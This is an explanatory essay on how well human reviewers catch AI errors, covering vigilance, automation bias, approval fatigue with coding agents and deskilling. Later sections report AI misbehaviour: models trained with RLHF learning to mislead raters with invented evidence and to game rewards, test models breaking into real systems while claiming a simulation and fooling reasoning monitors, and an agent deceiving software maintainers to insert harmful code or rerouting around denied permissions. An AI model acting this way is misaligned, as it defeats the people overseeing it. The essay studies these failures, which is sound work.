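AI advice can also shift people's thresholds without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people in Britain judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help, some saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide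 that the theme was present. In a forensic laboratory, this shift would produce more false matches, and a manager who tracked only accuracy would not notice it. People who explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as those without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given a bare recommendation.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published laboratory studies in which people watched for brief targets and detected fewer of them as time went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

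Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace a debate since the 1960s about whether tired observers become less sensitive, become more reluctant to report a target, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is a change in the threshold for reporting a target, driven by motivation and effort. But sensitivity does seem to fall in some tasks. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity dropped sharply between the first block and the last. The drop was less than half as large among people who received periodic feedback on their performance.

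Most of these tasks are much duller than reading insurance claims, which differ from one another. They are more like a supervisor's job of watching a dashboard in case refusals suddenly double.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a mock baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking out for hazards, so practice doesn't eliminate the problem. Real targets can be rarer than those in most experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put them at well below 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

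Inattention is one explanation for missed mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

But rarity can lower the catch rate of a perfectly attentive reviewer too. If overrides are final and all mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer who wants as few wrong decisions as possible should object only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. At the insurer, the odds start at 49 to 1 in favour of the recommendation, so the impression has to be suspicious enough to outweigh them. In the standard model, this puts the best threshold at

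c = ln(49) / d′

For the effective reviewer, the best threshold is 1.57, as in the bottom row of the table. At that threshold, the reviewer knowingly lets almost two thirds of the mistakes through, because stopping more of them would mean reversing an even larger number of correct decisions. The insurer then makes about 15 wrong decisions a week, compared with 53 at the lower threshold and 20 with no reviewer. If half of all recommendations were wrong, the best threshold would be 0, and a reviewer with the same skill would catch 89 percent of the mistakes.

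An insurer that buys a more accurate AI system should therefore expect its reviewers to miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes. If a wrong refusal does much more harm than an unnecessary second look, the insurer can counteract this by telling reviewers about that difference in harm and sending stopped cases to a second doctor.

Other remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. It also increased false alarms, as expected if it mostly made people more willing to report a target.

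### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A claims reviewer who confirms a wrong refusal makes an error of commission. A reviewer who looks only at the claims the software marked as doubtful will make errors of omission.

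The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 25 percent and very experienced ones 46 percent.

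Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports a similar gap. Physicians were right 85 to 93 percent of the time when the AI's advice was correct, depending on the type of explanation, and 24 to 26 percent of the time when it was wrong.

These gaps exaggerate the harm that wrong advice does, because they compare it with correct advice, which helps people, rather than with no advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* asked people to interpret X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points. The loss is far smaller than the gap of 35 to 60 points in the mammography study, though deciding first may have made people harder to sway.

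Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error, and colleagues have also objected to the name "automation bias", arguing that it mislabels the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result will often reach a wrong diagnosis, and nobody calls this a bias towards laboratories. It is reasonable to follow an adviser who is usually right, even though doing so will sometimes lead to mistakes.

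To show that automation itself is the problem, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice from a human and from a machine. Susanne Gaube and colleagues did roughly this in *Do as AI say* (2021), giving 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays that was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made the physicians less accurate under either label, and the radiologists among them rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least for physicians in 2021. However, one cause of automation bias listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is that people may see an automated system as superior to their own judgement, and this belief may be more common now that the systems are better.

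The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the harm, since a missed tumour harms the patient just as much whatever we call the error. If the problem is wrong information, warning doctors about machines won't help much, and giving them a second, independent source will help more.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when a good system goes bad. Most experiments instead mix right and wrong advice throughout. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help, and told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But they had edited its recommendations so that it was right 90 percent of the time in the first ten trials, 60 percent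 in the second ten, 50 percent in the third ten and never in the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its recommendation. They therefore caught 58 percent of its mistakes, while random guessing would have caught 50 percent. Even in the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 90 percent.

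After the experiment, only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 percent said they had noticed it becoming less reliable. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although by then it had given ten wrong answers in a row.

The sample makes these results somewhat less alarming. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 37.5 percent were final-year medical students and another 40 percent were residents, and only 11 percent specialised in cardiology. They worked in a laboratory with isolated recordings, so they could not examine the patient or look at other test results. However, they also worked without the pressure of other patients waiting.

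In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much this mismatch contributed to that block's results. It probably didn't make the sounds much harder to classify, because half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly across the four blocks.

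### Does it help to judge first?

The study with those 24 participants tested a popular remedy for over-reliance, which is to have people commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. They then have to look at the evidence themselves, and they have something to compare the AI's answer with. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

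Judging first did not help with the heart sounds. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52 percent of the time after seeing the AI's answer, compared with 65 percent for those who saw it straight away. With 24 people per group, the gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives no sign of a benefit. When the AI became unreliable, people in the judge-first group started with better answers but gave some of them up.

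Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. During the experiment, participants became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were as good as before. This confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had heard that the AI was 96 percent accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement with it as a sign of their own incompetence.

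*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, also found no larger gain when clinicians judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion. Clinicians scored 85 percent on diagnostic cases when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it gave its opinion second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Clinicians without AI scored 75 percent, and the AI alone scored 87 percent. However, people can raise these overall scores by agreeing with an AI that is usually right, while an overseer's main task is to catch its mistakes.

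The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were more encouraging about catching exceptions, because estimating the price first seemed to help people correct the model's large error. That error was obvious once someone thought about the apartment, whereas a heart murmur can be hard to hear. Judging first may help mainly when people can be confident in their own answer. Even when they can't, it may be worth the extra time, because the practice could help reviewers keep their skills.

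### Overseers and a discriminatory system

An AI system can be accurate and still unfair, and spotting unfairness is a different task from spotting a wrong diagnosis. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a catch rate for unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on this question, run at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants for jobs or loans and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades for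 the applicants from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This made no difference to how closely they followed the AI. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

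Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice) rather than automation bias. The professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time even when the grades were two steps apart, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They followed it too little to benefit from its accuracy, but its advice still reversed the direction of their gender bias.

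It is unclear from the experiment whether the participants failed to recognise discrimination or didn't mind it. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed, with no penalty for discriminating, and the generic model was the more accurate one, at about 91 percent compared with 85. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override. Real recruiters often have similar incentives, so they could fail in the same way, and better detection alone would not fix this. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers had the power to intervene and had been told of the problem, but may have lacked a fitting intention.

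### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers can do as much damage by distrusting a good system as by trusting a bad one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

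The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. According to figures quoted in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat both when the human was better (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). The average loss was also less clear in the newest experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

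The loss appears again in more recent evidence. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, all with generative AI. By October 2026 it included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allow the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

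*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a review of 52 medical studies by Liu and colleagues. The review found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

One reason is that people give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study in which 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, because they discounted its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on a system when it is more reliable, but the increase is smaller than the reliability warrants.

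In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both West Point cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These are shares of all trials, so they depend partly on how often the advice was wrong. The experiment could not measure errors of omission.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) covers an essay in the medical journal JAMA. Its four authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors, having humans correct its errors is likely to make care worse. Two of them, Neal and Vinod Khosla, have financial interests in medical AI, and all four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

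This argument is strongest where the human's answer replaces the AI's. It is weaker for a reviewer who can only stop an output and send it for a closer look, since a false alarm causes a delay rather than a wrong decision. Average performance also counts a trivial error the same as a fatal one. A hospital might accept slightly lower overall accuracy from a doctor who reliably prevents the worst mistakes, but it would need evidence that the doctor does so.

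### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the report gets the label "mandatory screen-in", and workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

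The county later discovered that a glitch had fed wrong data into the tool, making some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

The tool changed how the workers behaved, but they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the others. The follow-up visits suggest that this was good judgement, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the other families visited in the same range.

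Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those given that label by mistake. Overestimates below the highest range of scores had little visible effect on their decisions.

If a decision to investigate counts as an objection to a low score, rates of 60 and 30 percent correspond to a signal-detection d′ of about 0.8. For reports with the mandatory label, where an objection is a decision not to investigate, the workers' d′ was at least 0.2, though the data don't allow a precise figure. Both are far below the imaginary effective reviewer's 2.49. These comparisons are rough because workers also had to consider matters other than risk, such as whether there had been a recent investigation.

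The recalculated score is only a prediction. The workers may not have realised the tool was faulty, and they apparently didn't report the glitch. They seem to have judged each family on other information and disagreed with the score when the two conflicted. This protects a child as well as knowingly catching the error would, but it won't get the software repaired.

### What makes detection more likely

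Comparing the call workers with the participants in the heart-sound experiment suggests that independent information is especially important. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct data after the glitch corrupted the tool's copy. The participants had only one recording and the AI's assessment of it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also name access to the underlying data as a key factor, although they could not test it. An insurer that shows its reviewers only the AI's summary of a file leaves them without independent information.

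Reviewers are also more likely to catch mistakes when checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance in such cases, although they can increase it in others. If the insurer's system refuses a claim because the policy expired on 3 March, the reviewer can look up the date. If it refuses because a treatment is "not medically necessary", the reviewer has to redo most of the work.

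The meta-analyses suggest giving people the parts of a task that they do better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This is a correlation across experiments that differ in many other ways, so dividing the work is worth testing but not proven to help.

Laboratory studies may underestimate how often people who care about the outcome catch an AI system's mistakes. Among the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), all four that found no automation bias had experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that did find it used online workers with no stake in the result. But the mammography study also had experts doing a familiar task, and even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than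 half of the wrong suggestions.

Feedback can keep people alert, as the vigilance experiments showed, but seeing outcomes is not always enough. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted patients with a fictitious disease by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors judged the treatment more effective for the supposedly responsive patients, although it worked equally well for both groups. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors still failed to notice. Reviewers may need someone to tell them when an approval was a mistake, instead of having to infer it from a pattern of outcomes.

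The call workers also had the advantage of learning to assess families before the county gave them a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never done the job without the score, would catch as many of its errors.

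## Does human review still work when AI agents do most of the work?

The call workers in Allegheny County had one score per report to accept or question. The overseer of an AI agent has far more to check, because the agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one as it goes and using tools such as a browser, an email account or a database. If the insurer used an agent, the agent might request a patient's records, write to the clinic, compare the reply with the policy and send the payment, asking the reviewer for permission at each step.

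If each claim takes 30 steps and the reviewer must approve every step, 1,000 requests a week become 30,000. In a 40-hour week, that leaves less than five seconds for each request, down from almost two and a half minutes. If the agents still make 20 mistakes a week, each in a single step, only one request in 1,500 is now wrong. To make as few wrong decisions as possible, a reviewer as skilled as the effective reviewer should now let about 95 percent of the mistakes through, up from 63 percent, according to the formula for the best threshold. Going back to the lower threshold that catches 80 percent of mistakes would hold up about 1,500 correct steps a week.

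Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people can judge a single step as well as a whole claim. A request to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds scrap or the only copy of a patient's records, and the reviewer may have to go back through a dozen earlier steps to find out which. Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. And the reviewer may lack the expertise to judge some of the work, for instance if a nurse has to review an agent's database code.

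### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first to work with agents every day, and they understand the technology better than most overseers will. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 of them, each lasting about an hour, in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

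The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces they could test separately. They could watch the agent as it worked, and they reviewed the result afterwards.

Most of the developers never went out of their way to look at the agent's reasoning while it was running, and those who did only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and quickly finished. Intervening also didn't work very well. One developer found that he or she couldn't steer an agent back once it had gone off track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

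Most of the checking therefore happened at the end, where developers faced a large amount of code that they hadn't written and understood only superficially. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. If they asked the agent to fix a mistake, they had to review everything again, since it might have changed other parts too. Some still read every line when the code was going into an important product. Others relied on shortcuts:

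- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But some shortcuts can reveal more than others. Good tests fail on many kinds of bad code, so passing them is evidence that the code is good, though weaker evidence if the agent wrote the tests. A sensible plan is evidence only if the agent followed it. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is not a check, because the developer would have approved bad code just as readily. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, which is reasonable only to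 the extent that the two don't make the same mistakes.

The interviews record what developers say they do, so they can't show how many mistakes the developers catch. They were also done before agents were used for much longer tasks, where watching the agent work would matter more and the final review would be harder.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

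Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Careful users could produce that rate, since most requests are probably for harmless commands and a perfect reviewer might approve even more. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which is better evidence of how they review. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. A plan also combines many steps in one request and provides context that a single command lacks.

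To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check that uses an AI model to block dangerous actions stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent.

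Even if the testers never refused a harmless command, their approval raised the odds that a command was harmless by a factor of at most 1.16 (1 / 0.864). They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, close to the airport screeners' 4 percent. Testers who got through that many requests may have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

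Adding human review to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so together they would have caught 89.6 percent instead of 89.0. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to those of the automated check, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic published these figures to promote the automated check, which it was about to make the default for most users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent. Anthropic's data on real use also favor the automated check but are weaker evidence. Among sessions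 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But the users in the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, so without an automated check, those users would have had none. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That is compatible with the experiment, because reviewing one important change is different from answering a sixtieth permission request in one afternoon.

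In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, similarly says that people who approve agents' actions go from doing a good job to an okay job and "pretty quickly" to a poor one. He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but get careless after weeks of false ones and eventually miss a real emergency.

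Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells AI services and agents are worth more to customers who don't have to pay someone to approve every step. It proposes instead "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity and whoever deployed it answers for what it does. Fixed rules also prohibit destructive actions, and each agent has limited privileges. Accountability may make people set those limits more carefully, but it can't restore a deleted database. Brandwine also describes agents that keep attempting a destructive step and, when denied permission, look for another way to do the same thing. A reviewer who refuses one request may see it again in a different form.

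### Does overseeing an AI system weaken the overseer?

Losing the skill to do the work is more serious than losing attention, which a reviewer can recover after a break. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated plants as an irony of automation. Operators have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, but they get little practice because the machine does the routine work.

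*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". In its account, agents present information in whatever way suits the software, at a speed and volume that people can't follow, so users skim and approve. They then practise the underlying task less, which makes them worse at noticing mistakes and more dependent on the agent's summary. It adds that developers make this worse by measuring speed and completed tasks while treating oversight as separate.

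The best-known evidence for loss of skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. The doctors didn't use it for every examination, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before the system arrived with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

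If the AI caused this drop, it matters for oversight because a doctor who looks only where the software points won't catch the growths it misses. But patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the two groups may have differed. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's prompt, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

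The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. It recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots sometimes fly without autopilot. People who enter a profession after AI agents are already in use would need this practice to learn the skill at all.

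Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent's user must authorise steps in an unfolding plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence comes from people who used AI to write or decide something, and few of the studies followed overseers of agents over time. The broad claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight is therefore plausible but not yet well tested.

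The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are sensible even if the decline is smaller than they fear. An organisation can let an agent do routine things freely and ask for approval only where human judgment is needed. It can have people review a finished unit of work instead of 30 separate steps, rotate them between tasks, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike designs that make them think harder. Developers who compete for users therefore have a reason to avoid such designs.

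### When AI systems learn to win approval

The reviewer's decisions can also change the AI system. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This improves the model's work if people can tell good work from bad, but otherwise it rewards whatever makes bad work look good.

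In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then asked people to judge within a few minutes whether each output was correct. After the training, people approved more of the outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

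A similar change at the insurer could lower the effective reviewer's catch rate from 80 to 56 percent without any change in the reviewer. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 4.75 to about 2.2. A manager who saw only that overrides fell would conclude that the system had improved.

Those experiments used small models that are now old, but the problem has not gone away. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic could spot these habits because they were conspicuous. It would be much harder to notice a model that had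 learned to write summaries slightly more persuasive than its work deserved.

Human reviewers also contributed to the wider problem. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for example because a model could earn rewards by cheating, and a person then decided whether each flag was right. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the models kept training on the flawed tasks.

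Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve quickly, the developer counts their approvals as successes, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed plans that make people even less careful. They present this as a possibility and don't document a complete case, but each step is realistic and the loop could arise without anyone wanting careless overseers. They argue that developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. At the insurer, this could mean having a second doctor re-examine a sample of approved claims from the patient's full file, without seeing the agent's summary.

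### Missing isolation in Anthropic's tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems, so that they know what safeguards it needs. These tests are supposed to run without internet access. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that some of its tests had been connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open without either company knowing. The models reached the internet and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

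The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either, so the earlier lack of complaints had been almost no evidence that the tests were isolated. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment would have been a much better check. Anthropic now wants evaluators to confirm the isolation before every test.

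Anthropic's search for runs in which models broke into real systems shows that agents produce far more work than people can review. Those runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic reported in September that its first search, which it had delegated to AI, had missed a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person who spent one minute on each suspicious transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work.

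Using AI to examine the transcripts made the search possible, but automated reviewers can also be misled. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that could block actions as they happened caught this behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

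Anthropic was persuaded at first too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence to suit their task and had been reckless. When researchers changed the record of the worst incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

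### The maintainer who said no

In another incident that July, a person did stop an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. Unlike Anthropic, it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceived the people who ran the project to get the code approved, but one of them refused to approve it.

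The maintainer had advantages that many reviewers lack. Nobody could add the code without the maintainer's approval, so a refusal was enough to keep it out. The maintainer could also read the proposed change and presumably knew the project well. People who look after their own project also have a strong reason to protect it, unlike a reviewer whose employer wants the queue cleared.

We can't estimate from one refusal how often maintainers catch such attempts, particularly as a successful one might never be discovered. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's own oversight was slower than the maintainer's. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team noticed unusual data transfers only on 28 July and then stopped all the runs within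 about an hour. The team found the transfers through general security monitoring. AISI had no system for watching this exercise as it ran, but is now building one.

### A proof that nobody has to read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of computer code long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would take 590 days. Yet a day later mathematicians and programmers certified that the proof was correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

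They could do this because the code was in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however many steps there are. A model can learn to win over a human rater, but a persuasive explanation has no effect on whether the kernel accepts a proof.

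People still had to judge whether the right statement had been proved. A computer can confirm that 17 million lines prove a formula, but a mathematician has to confirm that the formula expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Here the formula was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that formula.

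Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard looks at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In around 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

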